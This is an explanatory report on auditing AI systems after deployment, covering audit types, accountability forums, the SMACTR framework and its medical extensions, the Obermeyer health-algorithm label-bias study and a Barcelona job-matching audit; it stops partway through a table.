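# Auditing AI systems after deployment: monitoring, contestation and remediation

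## What is an AI audit, and what is supposed to happen after it?

An AI audit examines a named AI system, or the organisation that runs it, against stated expectations. The auditors are separate from the people who built the system, and their purpose is to make someone answer for what they find. Employers, courts, lenders and welfare offices use software that scores or ranks people, and audits are among the main tools that researchers and governments have proposed for keeping such software in check. Auditors may examine a system before anyone uses it or after it is in use on real cases, when a fault may have hurt people by the time anyone notices it.

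In Penn Engineering's interview *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, traces AI auditing to the "audit studies" of the 1960s, which social scientists ran to see whether employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws. Financial audits have the same aim, but a company under financial audit has to hand over its records, while most AI auditors work from outside without the company's help. One of the earliest known cases concerned SABRE, a flight-booking system that American Airlines developed in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept disappearing from the search results, and they compiled the evidence. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. The president of American Airlines replied, in effect, that the airline had built the system to favour itself. The Board eventually banned the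 bias, which the rival airlines had no power to do themselves.

### What counts as an audit

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* found no settled meaning for "algorithmic audit". Some laws and policies use the word "audit" for a self-assessment, others for a rigorous review by independent bodies with access to the data. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a survey of audit work inside and outside universities, gives a definition precise enough to use. Under this definition, an audit must be independent, meaning that the people doing the measuring are operationally separate from the team that engineered the system, even if both work for the same company. It must have an identified target, such as a particular product, model or dataset, and compare that target with stated expectations, which can be as exact as a legal threshold or as vague as a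 list of AI principles. It must also aim at accountability. The survey used this last criterion to exclude many academic papers that studied fairness or safety in the abstract, with no link to a judgement about a real system.

An audit differs from ordinary testing most clearly in its independence. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) suggests that a product team's examination of its own work is better called "evaluation" or "assurance".

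An audit's result can depend on which expectation the system is judged against. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool sold by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. ProPublica found that the scores wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at a higher rate than white defendants. Northpointe answered that its scores were fair by a different standard, calibration, under which a given score should correspond to the same rate of reoffending in every group. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the dispute to show how two analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions when nobody has fixed the criterion. An organisation facing an unwelcome finding can then also dispute the criterion instead of changing the system.

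### Who does the auditing

In an **internal audit**, the organisation's own employees examine the system, working apart from the product team. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out the best-known framework. Employees can see training data and unfinished versions of a model, which companies often guard as trade secrets, and their findings can feed into a decision to abandon a product before launch. However, outsiders rarely see the results. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a study of the auditing field based on 152 survey responses and ten interviews, reports little transparency about whether companies carry out their internal auditors' recommendations. Occasionally the outcome becomes public. In 2018, news emerged that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

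In a **commissioned audit**, the organisation chooses and pays an outside firm or researcher to carry it out. Pymetrics and HireVue, which both sell software for screening job candidates, commissioned audits that drew criticism. Researchers working as contractors for pymetrics examined its code, tested the software on deliberately biased data, and then published their methods and results. Other researchers objected in an open letter that pymetrics was marketing the work as a "third-party audit" although the company had funded it and several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue hired the audit firm ORCAA, and critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

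An **independent external audit** is done by people who have no contract with the organisation: journalists, academics, campaign groups or regulators. ProPublica's work on COMPAS is the standard example. These auditors choose which systems to examine and can publish what they like. Except for regulators, most can only feed inputs into a system and record the outputs, and they risk retaliation from the company when they publish.

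Sources label audits so differently that a reader can easily mistake one kind for another. Raji and colleagues use "internal" to mean employees. Birhane and colleagues count anyone with a contractual relationship to the target as internal, including the auditors that the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to hire. Cen and Alur (2024) call those same auditors "external" in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

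| Who carries out the audit | *Who Audits the Auditors?* | Birhane and colleagues | Cen and Alur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees (internal audit) | first-party | internal | internal |
| A hired outsider (commissioned audit) | second-party | internal | external |
| Outsiders with no contract (independent external audit) | third-party | external | third-party |

### Providers, deployers and the moment of the audit

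Responsibility for a system usually falls on more than one organisation. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines the *provider* as the body that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* is the body that uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. A hospital that buys diagnostic software is a deployer, and the firm that sold it is the provider. If the hospital had commissioned the software and run it under its own name, it would be both. An auditor may need access to both the provider and the deployer, because the deployer sees the real cases and the provider is usually the one able to change the model.

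Audits can take place before deployment, during a trial period of limited release and redesign, or after a system is in wide use. Raji and colleagues designed theirs for the period before launch, arguing that external audits tend to happen after a system has already harmed its users. That is a good reason to audit early, but systems still need auditing after launch. Vadlamani and colleagues list what a test before launch tends to miss: incoming data may shift, people change their behaviour in response to the outputs, and users find purposes that nobody planned for. The model is also only one part of a working system that includes data feeds, other software and human decisions.

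An audit after deployment can be a one-off response to an incident, a periodic check or a continuous one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers the most capable general-purpose systems, warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the models and the software around them. This is less of a problem for a benefits office that keeps the same scoring model for years, though its applicants and data will still change.

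### Accountability needs a forum

Much of the writing on AI accountability takes its central idea from political scientist Mark Bovens's 2007 article about European government, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*, which can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor is first obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can then question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

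Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions. Bovens holds that it does, because this possibility distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. His definition uses the word "consequences" because "sanctions" sounded too formal and too negative. Consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and someone other than the body hearing the account may impose them. For example, ombudsmen and many public audit offices can expose mismanagement and recommend improvements, but they usually can't enforce their recommendations. Instead, parliament puts pressure on a minister, who puts pressure on the agency.

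An AI auditor is in much the same position. The audit helps a forum at the informing and questioning stages, but others have to impose the consequences. NTIA calls audits accountability "inputs" and the consequences that regulators, courts and markets impose "outputs". Diakopoulos adds that a forum must itself work to understand an audit's information and apply it. On Bovens's account, transparency falls short of accountability because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum, and an audit report published on a website may have no reader with a duty to respond.

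Different audits therefore reach forums with different powers. Employees who audit their own company report mainly to its managers, who can withdraw a product immediately but whose decisions outsiders can't observe. Journalists report to the public, which can embarrass a company but can't order it to do anything. Some researchers have widened the model to include the people a system affects. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party beside actor and forum, often with courts settling disputes over harm. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, treat affected people and their allies as forums and describe organisations accepting, resisting or circumventing their demands. Treating them as forums stretches the original idea somewhat. Claimants can question and judge a welfare office, but if the office can ignore them without consequences,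 the last element of the definition is missing.

### From detection to verification

Birhane and colleagues describe an audit as a process with four stages: discovering possible harms, identifying the standards to apply, analysing performance, and communicating the results. The process ends with communication. Any repair happens afterwards, and mostly in other people's hands. For a fault in a system already in use, the full chain has six links:

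1. **Detect** the fault.
2. **Assign** it to a person or organisation responsible for dealing with it.
3. **Decide** what to do, with the authority to do it.
4. **Fix** the model, the process around it, or both, or withdraw the system.
5. **Repair** the harm already done to particular people.
6. **Verify** that the fix and the repair worked.

A hypothetical case shows how each link can fail. A council buys a tool that scores housing benefit applications for fraud risk. When a score passes a threshold, the council withholds payment until a caseworker has checked the claim, which takes seven weeks. Over a year, 10,000 eligible people apply. The tool delays payment to 400 of the 2,000 whose wages vary from month to month (20%) and to 320 of the 8,000 with steady wages (4%). The tool treats changes in pay as a sign of undeclared income.

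The council might never detect this. Its monthly report gives only the overall share of entitled applicants whose payments the tool delayed. That figure, 7.2%, looks tolerable and hides the fivefold difference. The council doesn't record whether an applicant's wages vary, so it can't calculate the two rates. Some applicants also give up when the money doesn't arrive, and they drop out of the data.

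Suppose a local advice charity collects enough cases to expose the pattern. The council now has to *assign* the fault. It points out that the software company built the model, and the company points out that the council chose the threshold at which payments stop. Raji and colleagues observe that problems which emerge after deployment can be hard or impossible to trace to their source. Here, even a perfect trace would lead to two organisations, each with a reason to wait for the other to act.

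The charity's findings go to the council's contract manager, who can report a software problem to the company but can't suspend the tool. The director, who can suspend it, never hears of the findings, so nobody decides whether to keep using it. Raji and colleagues stress the need to identify the decision-makers who can drive a response to an audit's results. A director who looked at the figures and gave reasons for keeping the tool running would at least have made a decision that a forum could question.

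Even if the director acts, the fix may not correct the fault. Retraining the model would take months, and Vadlamani and colleagues point out that deployed systems have to be corrected quickly, which rules out full retraining. So the council raises the threshold instead. This halves the number of people delayed, to 200 with variable wages and 160 with steady ones, and spares 360 people a seven-week wait. But the rates are now 10% and 2%, so an entitled applicant with variable wages is still five times as likely to wait as one with steady wages.

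Even a perfect fix to the software would help only future applicants. It would do nothing for the 720 people whose payments stopped last year, some of whom borrowed money or fell behind on the rent. To *repair* the harm, the council has to find them, pay what it still owes and consider compensation, which it can do only if it kept records of whom the tool flagged. The applicants who gave up are harder to find, and they may have lost the most. An ombudsman could help here. Bovens notes that ombudsmen can be very effective in securing redress even without formal power to punish.

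The company retrains the model, tests it on its own data and reports that the disparity has gone. The council then closes the case. To *verify* the fix, someone has to compare the same two groups in live applications, using the measure that exposed the fault, and check that the people the council owed have received their money. The comparison needs repeating later because a new feed of payroll data or a change in the benefit rules could bring the disparity back.

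## What does the framework of Raji and colleagues require, and how much of it applies after launch?

The best-known method for an internal audit is meant for a product that the company is still building, an earlier stage than the one at which the council had trouble with its fraud tool. Raji and colleagues, nine researchers of whom eight worked at Google, presented the method in January 2020. It is called SMACTR after its five stages: Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. An artifact is any document or record that the audit uses or produces, and the artifacts from all five stages together form the audit report.

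The auditors judge the product against the organisation's own declared principles. By 2020 at least 63 initiatives had published statements of AI principles, and critics complained that these were vague and provided little accountability. Raji and colleagues still proposed using such principles, because firmer standards were lacking, and asking how the product might fail to meet each one. Ordinary quality assurance doesn't answer that question, because a model can pass every engineering test and still treat some groups badly, just as a power plant can produce electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings. The drawback is that an organisation will get an easy audit if its principles demand little of it.

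### Why the audit comes before launch

Raji and colleagues wanted audits to start early, partly because external audits usually come late and partly for a technical reason. Machine learning mixes its data sources together, so engineers can't improve one part of a model without changing the rest, a problem earlier researchers had named "Change Anything Change Everything". Repairing a model after launch therefore risks creating a new fault elsewhere. Before launch, the team can still redesign or drop the product, and writing down the model's purpose, data and design helps them spot hazards in time to do so.

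The fixed sequence of stages is also meant to make audit results harder to dismiss. Audits depend on human judgement, which gives a product team an excuse to reject results it dislikes. Surveys of tax compliance in several countries had suggested that a fixed, vetted method is one of the most effective ways to make companies respect an audit. Raji and colleagues hoped for the same effect in AI, but they didn't test whether engineers act on SMACTR's findings more readily than on those of other audits. They also conceded that the process is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which fits badly with the speed of most AI development.

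### Tools from aviation, medicine and finance

Most of SMACTR's parts come from industries that have audited themselves for decades. The central one is *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), a standard tool of safety engineering. A team looks for ways a proposed design could fail, works out what each failure would cause, and decides which failures to prevent first. The team starts with problems already known from published research and from the product's designers, engineers and managers. For a camera that takes a picture when someone smiles, one entry might list a failure (the camera ignores a customer whose smile looks unusual), its effect (the customer misses the photograph) and its cause (the training pictures contained few such faces).

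Aircraft and car makers have used FMEA widely. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, date its use in health care to the early 1990s. Raji and colleagues knew of nobody who had applied it to the ethical risks of large-scale AI products. They also took the checklist from aviation, but warned against yes/no questions because people tick the boxes without thinking.

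SMACTR ranks failures in an *ethical risk analysis chart*, which combines how likely each failure is with how much damage it would do, and labels the result "high", "mid" or "low". Auditors judge severity from their earlier research and interviews, and likelihood from how often the failure occurred in *adversarial testing*, where testers choose inputs meant to break the system. Because testers pick difficult cases on purpose, their failure rate is a weak basis for estimating how often ordinary users will run into the problem. Auditors would need data from real use for that, which they don't have before launch, except perhaps from similar products.

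US law requires medical device makers to control and document their design process, and a *design history file* holds the evidence that they did. The file includes a hazard analysis, which the maker has to update as new risks are discovered. SMACTR adapts this into an *algorithmic design history file*, which collects the audit's documents so that someone can later reconstruct the key decisions and events in a product's development.

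SMACTR bases the auditor's position in the company on financial auditing. When accounting systems were first automated in the 1950s, corporate auditors kept to manual procedures and worked "around the computer". After the Equity Funding Corporation scandal and a new anti-corruption law in the 1970s, companies built more controls into these systems, and auditors had to examine the systems directly. Internal financial auditors now typically have unrestricted access to people and records across the company, and SMACTR depends on AI auditors having similar access.

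### Two invented clients, stage by stage

Raji and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary consultancy, Company X, which has adopted five principles covering transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client wants a smile detector to trigger the cameras in its photo booths, and another wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse, similar to real systems that researchers had studied. Company X audits both projects before building anything it would deliver to the clients.

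| Stage | Product and engineering teams supply | Auditors write | Draws on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Statement of principles; product requirements document | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment | – |
| Mapping | – | Stakeholder map; record of interviews | Failure modes and effects analysis |
| Artifact Collection | Model cards; datasheets | Checklist of required documents | – |
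| Testing | – | Adversarial test results; ethical risk analysis chart | Updated failure analysis |
| Reflection | – | Summary report | Remediation and risk mitigation plan; design history file |

During **Scoping**, the auditors hardly touch the system. They read the product requirements, list the intended uses and look for similar products. In an ethical review, they consider who the product is likely to affect and how. The review should include independent experts and members of marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. The auditors then carry out a social impact assessment to judge how severe the possible harms are. The photo booth seems to risk little more than inconvenience and disappointed customers, but a bad child-abuse screening model could contribute to a child's death or split up a family.

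In the **mapping** stage, the auditors record who on the product and engineering teams did what, so that later investigators know whom to question. They also interview the developers, because a series of sensible local decisions about datasets and model design can add up to a harmful product. These interviews should reveal the values behind technical choices. For the child-abuse tool, a false positive may separate a family that could have recovered, and a false negative may leave a child in danger. Engineers can't set the balance between the two errors on technical grounds alone. The failure analysis also starts at this stage. One possible failure is that the photo booth excludes autistic people, or people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

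In **Artifact Collection**, the auditors use their checklist to see whether the necessary documents exist. If any are missing, the auditors can sometimes require the product team to write them, or they write them themselves. A *model card* describes how a model was built, its purpose and how it performs for different groups of people. A *datasheet* describes where a dataset came from and what it contains. The smile detector was trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The collection is fairly balanced by gender, but 77.8% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, and 85.8% fall into one of two skin-tone groups. The model card also includes a warning that a client might treat a smile as proof of happiness.

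The auditors do most of their hands-on work in the **Testing** stage. They try to make the smile detector fail, using images chosen on the basis of the failure analysis, and find that it performs worse for some under-represented groups. They run the child-abuse model on a varied set of family profiles to check whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. The smile detector's use of faces and the child-abuse model's use of children's records also create privacy risks.

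In the **reflection** stage, auditors compare the test results with the principles, and the two projects have different outcomes. For the photo booth, Company X could retrain the model on more varied faces and describe a smile as a pose, not an emotion. It could also leave the automatic trigger off until the customer agrees to it, and add a privacy notice. It could then approve the product. The child-abuse project may stall or end, because the team may be unable to make the fixes needed for such a dangerous use. Because both cases are invented, they can't show that real auditors would reach these decisions or that real managers would accept them. They do show why the audit's timing matters to Raji and colleagues, since Company X can drop the child-abuse tool before it is used on any family.

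Neither story continues past the decision to launch. The one about photo booths doesn't include a later check of whether the retrained detector works for the people it used to miss.

### How much of it applies after launch

Some of Raji and colleagues' reasoning also applies after launch. They cite the lesson from aviation that complex systems drift towards danger unless people stay vigilant, and they point out that tiny risks add up. If a failure has probability $p$ each time someone uses a system, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ uses is $1-(1-p)^n$. If the chance per use is one in a million, a test on 10,000 cases before launch has about a 1% chance of encountering the failure. The chance of at least one failure is 63% after a million real uses and above 99.9% after ten million. A widely used product therefore needs monitoring after launch, even if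 it has had as much testing beforehand as is realistic.

However, Raji and colleagues provide only a few tools for that period. They note that adversarial testing of launched products "can be a best practice", and that the auditors should update the failure analysis with the results. The remediation and risk mitigation plan, which the audit and engineering teams draw up together, ranks the problems that engineers could fix for a future deployment or version. The design history file and the stakeholder map help later investigators trace a fault to a decision and to the people who made it. The last column of the framework's overview diagram, reproduced in *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), is headed "Post audit" and lists go/no-go decisions, design mitigations and tracking of implementation. The council in the earlier example needed someone to track implementation,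 but Raji and colleagues don't explain in the 2020 article who should do it, or how.

Suppose the company that sold the council its fraud tool had followed SMACTR. Its auditors might well have listed irregular wages as a possible failure, and they might have persuaded the engineers to fix the model before anyone bought it. That would have been the best outcome for everyone. But if they had missed it, the framework would have done little to help the council's applicants:

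- **No monitoring interval.** SMACTR doesn't tell anyone to compare delays among applicants with steady and irregular wages after six months, or after any other period.
- **No complaints channel.** The framework brings outside voices into the ethical review before launch, but gives an applicant whose payment has stopped no way to reach the auditors. The stakeholder map lists people inside the organisation.
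- **No redress.** The remediation plan aims to reduce future risk. It doesn't require anyone to find the 720 people whose payments the tool delayed, or to pay them what they lost.
- **No owner or deadline.** The plan sorts problems by priority, but SMACTR doesn't require a named person to fix each one by a given date. A record of who built a component doesn't settle who has to repair it.
- **No follow-up audit.** Nobody has to return and check that the fix worked on live applications.

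Raji and colleagues describe internal audit as only one part of a larger system of checks, so it would be harsh to blame SMACTR for leaving out work they never meant it to cover. Still, the omissions are noticeable because two of the industries they borrowed from do more. Medical-device makers watch for safety problems after sale, a practice that Raji and colleagues mention, and must correct the faults they find. SMACTR adopts the device makers' design file but not this surveillance. An FMEA can also be checked against experience, but SMACTR includes no step for auditors to do this with reports from users. Shebl and colleagues made such a check in a UK hospital setting, where two teams analysed how the use of two antibiotics might go wrong and the researchers compared the results with the hospital trust's database of reported incidents.

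Raji and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with their remediation plan, which is that there was no agreed standard for how close to equal a model's performance must be across groups. Safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and Raji and colleagues thought that people working on AI ethics could develop similar standards. Until they do, a company can call almost any improvement sufficient. SMACTR provides no way to decide whether the council's higher threshold, which cut the delays but kept the disparity, counted as a fix.

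Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that internal audits are limited because auditors share an interest with their employer. They warn that an audit can become reputation management, and ask auditors to watch for their own biases and the organisation's. That is sensible advice, but it does not protect an auditor from a manager who wants different findings.

### Versions for systems already in use

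The most developed extension comes from medicine. Liu and colleagues kept SMACTR's five stages but divided the work between developers, who can change the model, and users such as hospitals, who usually can't. This division matters after launch because the hospital sees the errors first. It can then have a clinician check the outputs, stop using the tool for certain patients, or withdraw it.

Liu and colleagues also changed how auditors rank risks. Each failure gets a *risk priority number*, which combines scores for severity, frequency and sometimes how easily staff would detect the failure before it did harm. In an example audit of software that detects hip fractures on X-rays, severity and frequency were each scored from 1 to 4. The number is used to rank risks and provide a baseline for later audits, but Liu and colleagues stress that it doesn't measure safety and shouldn't be used to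 decide whether a risk is acceptable. The ranking can also mislead. If a team multiplies the scores, as is common in FMEA, a potentially fatal failure that happens at most once in six months (4 × 1) gets the same score as a trivial one that happens several times a day (1 × 4).

The hip-fracture audit shows what the testing stage can uncover. The software got 2.5% of cases wrong overall. The auditor reviewed the errors one by one and found that many involved patients with abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease. Nobody had labelled these patients in the data, so the auditor had to identify every such case. The error rate among them was 50%. Liu and colleagues judged that this group needed further monitoring, and that the developer might have to exclude such patients from the software's intended use if the problem was confirmed. However, the auditor worked with existing validation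 and test data, so the example gives little evidence about the difficulties of auditing a tool in daily use.

One of those difficulties is that hospitals often don't establish the correct answer for every live case, so auditors have to rely on weaker evidence, such as adverse event registers and user complaints. Another is that restricting a tool can create injustice. A hospital that sends patients with abnormal bones down a slower route may create a two-tier service. Suddenly withdrawing the tool can also hurt patients who were benefiting from it.

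Liu and colleagues' most useful addition may be the *hard stop threshold*, which they took from medical devices. Before deployment, the people responsible agree on a minimum level of performance, and they take the tool out of use immediately if monitoring shows that it has fallen below that level. This partly answers the question that Raji and colleagues left open, since someone has to set the limit in advance, when there is less pressure to keep a failing product running. The threshold works only if someone measures performance well enough to notice a breach, and if it covers the groups most at risk. A hard stop at 5% overall error would never have triggered for the hip-fracture software, despite its 50% error rate in one group.

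Their version ends by planning another audit, but they don't say how soon it should happen or who should carry it out. They also don't set out a procedure for compensating patients already harmed. The lack of a timetable is common in the field. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a review of ways to make medical AI fairer, found no formal requirements on how often internal or external audits should take place.

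Some researchers propose auditing continuously instead of at intervals. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) adapts an established procedure for auditing information systems and argues that, for machine learning, its phases of planning, fieldwork and reporting should run continuously because developers keep changing their models. *Auditing of AI* (2024) describes proposed software that would automatically check a system against relevant norms in nearly real time. *AuditMAI* (2024) outlines an infrastructure for continuous auditing, including services that suggest audit questions and collect the evidence to answer them. It would keep SMACTR's Scoping and Artifact Collection stages going after launch. Vadlamani and colleagues treat continuous auditing as a statistical problem in which auditors estimate the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit, even though the true outcomes may arrive late or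 never. These proposals would all help detect faults, but a person with the authority to act on alerts would still be needed, and an automatic check can only look for faults that someone has thought to specify.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, come closer to dealing with the missing owner. Building partly on SMACTR, they provide a matrix of what each group, from leaders and developers to end-users, is responsible for at every stage of a system's life, including monitoring. Assessors from outside the project team then interview each group about whether it did its part, score the system against a rubric of good practice, and recommend improvements. Kim and colleagues applied their framework to a document-tagging tool at a large private company and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, whereas Raji and colleagues used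 invented clients. Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts. Using the framework, they found problems specific to each system, but they call this early evidence and say that longer and larger studies are needed.

Outsiders without the organisation's cooperation can use much less of SMACTR. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examines the social network X from outside, using only a partial codebase. It lists the audit's dead ends and compares this list to what the Mapping and Artifact Collection stages would produce if auditors could not speak to engineers or see undisclosed settings. An outside auditor of a launched system may therefore spend much of the audit establishing what is missing.

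### Who has used it

There seems to be no public account of a company running all of SMACTR on one of its own products. The closest thing to a test on a system in use is a protocol by Kale, Liu and Denniston (2022), in *The Medical Algorithmic Audit*. They planned to apply the medical version of the framework to DERM, an AI tool that University Hospitals Birmingham had deployed to triage patients with suspected skin cancer. Clinicians and the developer would work through the five stages together, and the researchers would interview them about how well the audit detected safety problems and whether it fitted the hospital's existing procedures. This is the right kind of study for judging the framework after launch, but the protocol contains no results.

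Other examples are further from adoption. *Auditing Algorithms* (2020), a student thesis, tried SMACTR on RobBERT, a Dutch language model adapted to classify text as positive or negative. The thesis concluded that internal audits could become part of software development, but it dealt with early detection during development, not with a system in use. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes Liu and colleagues as having adopted SMACTR for medicine, but they did so as researchers writing a new framework, not as a hospital using one routinely.

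Individual documents used in the framework have been adopted more widely than the framework itself. VentureBeat's *Google researchers release audit framework to close AI accountability gap*, a news report from 2020, noted that Google Cloud was using model cards for some of its models, and Google announced cards for face detection and object detection. Model cards came from an earlier paper, though, so their use isn't evidence that Google was carrying out SMACTR audits. *State of the AI* describes similar practices in a hospital radiology group, which was formed in 2019 to develop and deploy its own algorithms and began monitoring them in earnest in spring 2024. Each algorithm now has a monitoring plan that includes an analysis of risks and hazards, much as SMACTR recommends, but the group doesn't present its plans as an application of SMACTR.

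The lack of public accounts doesn't prove that companies ignore the framework, since a company that used SMACTR to stop a bad product would have little reason to publicize it. Audits for outside readers leave more of a public record. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), for example, draws on first-hand experience of using its framework in bias audits required by a New York City law.

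## How does auditing an organisation differ from testing its model?

Testing is one of SMACTR's five stages, and the other four deal mainly with people, documents and decisions. Testing alone is a *technical evaluation*, which measures how a model or system behaves on chosen tests but doesn't oblige anyone to act on the result. For the council's fraud tool, an evaluation could produce the two delay rates, 20% and 4%. An auditor would also ask who chose the threshold, why a high score stops payment for seven weeks, and whether anyone who sees the figures can suspend the tool.

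Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation operating it, so they count an audit as one kind of evaluation. In the audits they propose, outsiders assess a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards and check whether the developer's claims about safety and security are true. Both tasks depend on access to information that the developer doesn't publish.

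| | Technical evaluation | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A model or system, on chosen inputs | The system in its setting, including the people who set its purpose, run it and act on its outputs |
| Standard | A metric, such as accuracy, which the tester often picks | Expectations that exist apart from the test: a law, a professional standard or the organisation's declared principles |
| Evidence | Inputs and outputs | Test results, plus contracts, records of decisions, interviews, complaints and what happened to real people |
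| Who receives the result | Usually the developers, or the readers of a paper | A forum that can question the organisation, such as its board, a regulator or a court |
| Who must act | Nobody, unless a rule or contract adds a duty | The organisation, which has to answer for each finding, though the auditor can rarely force it to |
| When the work ends | When the tester reports the measurements | Ideally when someone has verified the fix, but often when the auditor delivers the report |

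Many audits don't meet the description in the right-hand column. Aerospace audits come closer than those in most industries. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) lists three conditions they meet: the auditors are independent and external, they follow a traceable process under a standard or certification scheme, and they test at the level where the fault would occur. If a fault arises only when an aircraft's parts work together, the parts need to be tested together. For AI, the level to test often includes the office or hospital that uses the model.

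### A health-care algorithm that passed the usual tests

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so they use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had records from 2013 to 2015 for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients. The records included the algorithm's inputs, each patient's score, and later costs and illnesses, far more than most outside researchers get. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

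The algorithm would have passed several tests. It didn't use race as an input. It predicted future medical costs, which was how the Society of Actuaries measured accuracy when it compared ten leading products, including this one. It was also well calibrated, the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found average costs of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5% of scores.

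The fault was in what the developers chose to predict. The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, and the developers used cost as a proxy for need. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because Black patients faced more barriers to getting care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

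Researchers call this *label bias*, the label being the quantity that developers train a model to predict. Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of economics lecture slides, expresses it in symbols. Let $Y^*$ be a patient's true need and $\tilde{Y}$ the label used in its place. The label can be right on average, so that $E[\tilde{Y}] = E[Y^*]$, and still be too low for one group and too high for another:

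$$E[\tilde{Y} - Y^* \mid \text{Black}] < 0 < E[\tilde{Y} - Y^* \mid \text{White}]$$

A test that compares the model's predictions with $\tilde{Y}$ can't detect this, however large the sample, because $Y^*$ doesn't appear in the test.

To find the fault, someone has to ask what the programme is for and whether the label measures that. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that every consequential audit should begin with a similar question, "Who defined the problem?", and explain why each proxy represents the underlying goal. An ordinary technical test can then provide the answer. Obermeyer and colleagues repeated the calibration check using illness instead of cost. Any tester with the medical records could have done the same, but a tester whose job was to check a cost predictor had no reason to.

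The study's best-known figure is easy to misread. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but it comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on how ill people turned out to be, which a model has to predict. When the researchers trained new models on different labels, the change was smaller:

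| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A better label would have nearly doubled the Black share but left it well below 46.5%. It would also have made the model worse at finding expensive patients. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money might reasonably have kept the cost label, and auditors cannot learn from a test which aim the programme should have.

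The hospital also had a human check, which a test of the model alone would ignore. Doctors influenced who actually enrolled, and 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, at the same enrolment rates, the figure would have been 18.3%. If it had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health, the figure would have been 29.2%. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even this may overstate the doctors' effect, since the difference between 18.3% and 19.2% was not statistically significant (p = 0.83). An auditor who read only the hospital's procedures would have seen that doctors reviewed the scores, and might have counted this as a safeguard.

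### Seven stages of a job search in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches job seekers with vacancies. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who turns the requirements into keywords and filters. A commercial platform called TalentClue searches the candidate database and returns matching profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer makes the final choice. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of all seven stages of this process, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022. Galdón-Clavell works for the audit firm Eticas and carried out the audit within an EU research project, with the agency's cooperation. The funding restricted the audit to bias and fairness.

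Overall, women seemed to do about as well as men. They made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The results looked different when Galdón-Clavell broke down the shortlisting figures by type of job. The last column below gives the women's shortlisting rate divided by the men's. US employment guidelines treat a ratio under 0.80 as a warning sign, and New York City's compulsory audits report a similar kind of ratio, but EU and Spanish law have no such threshold.

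| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
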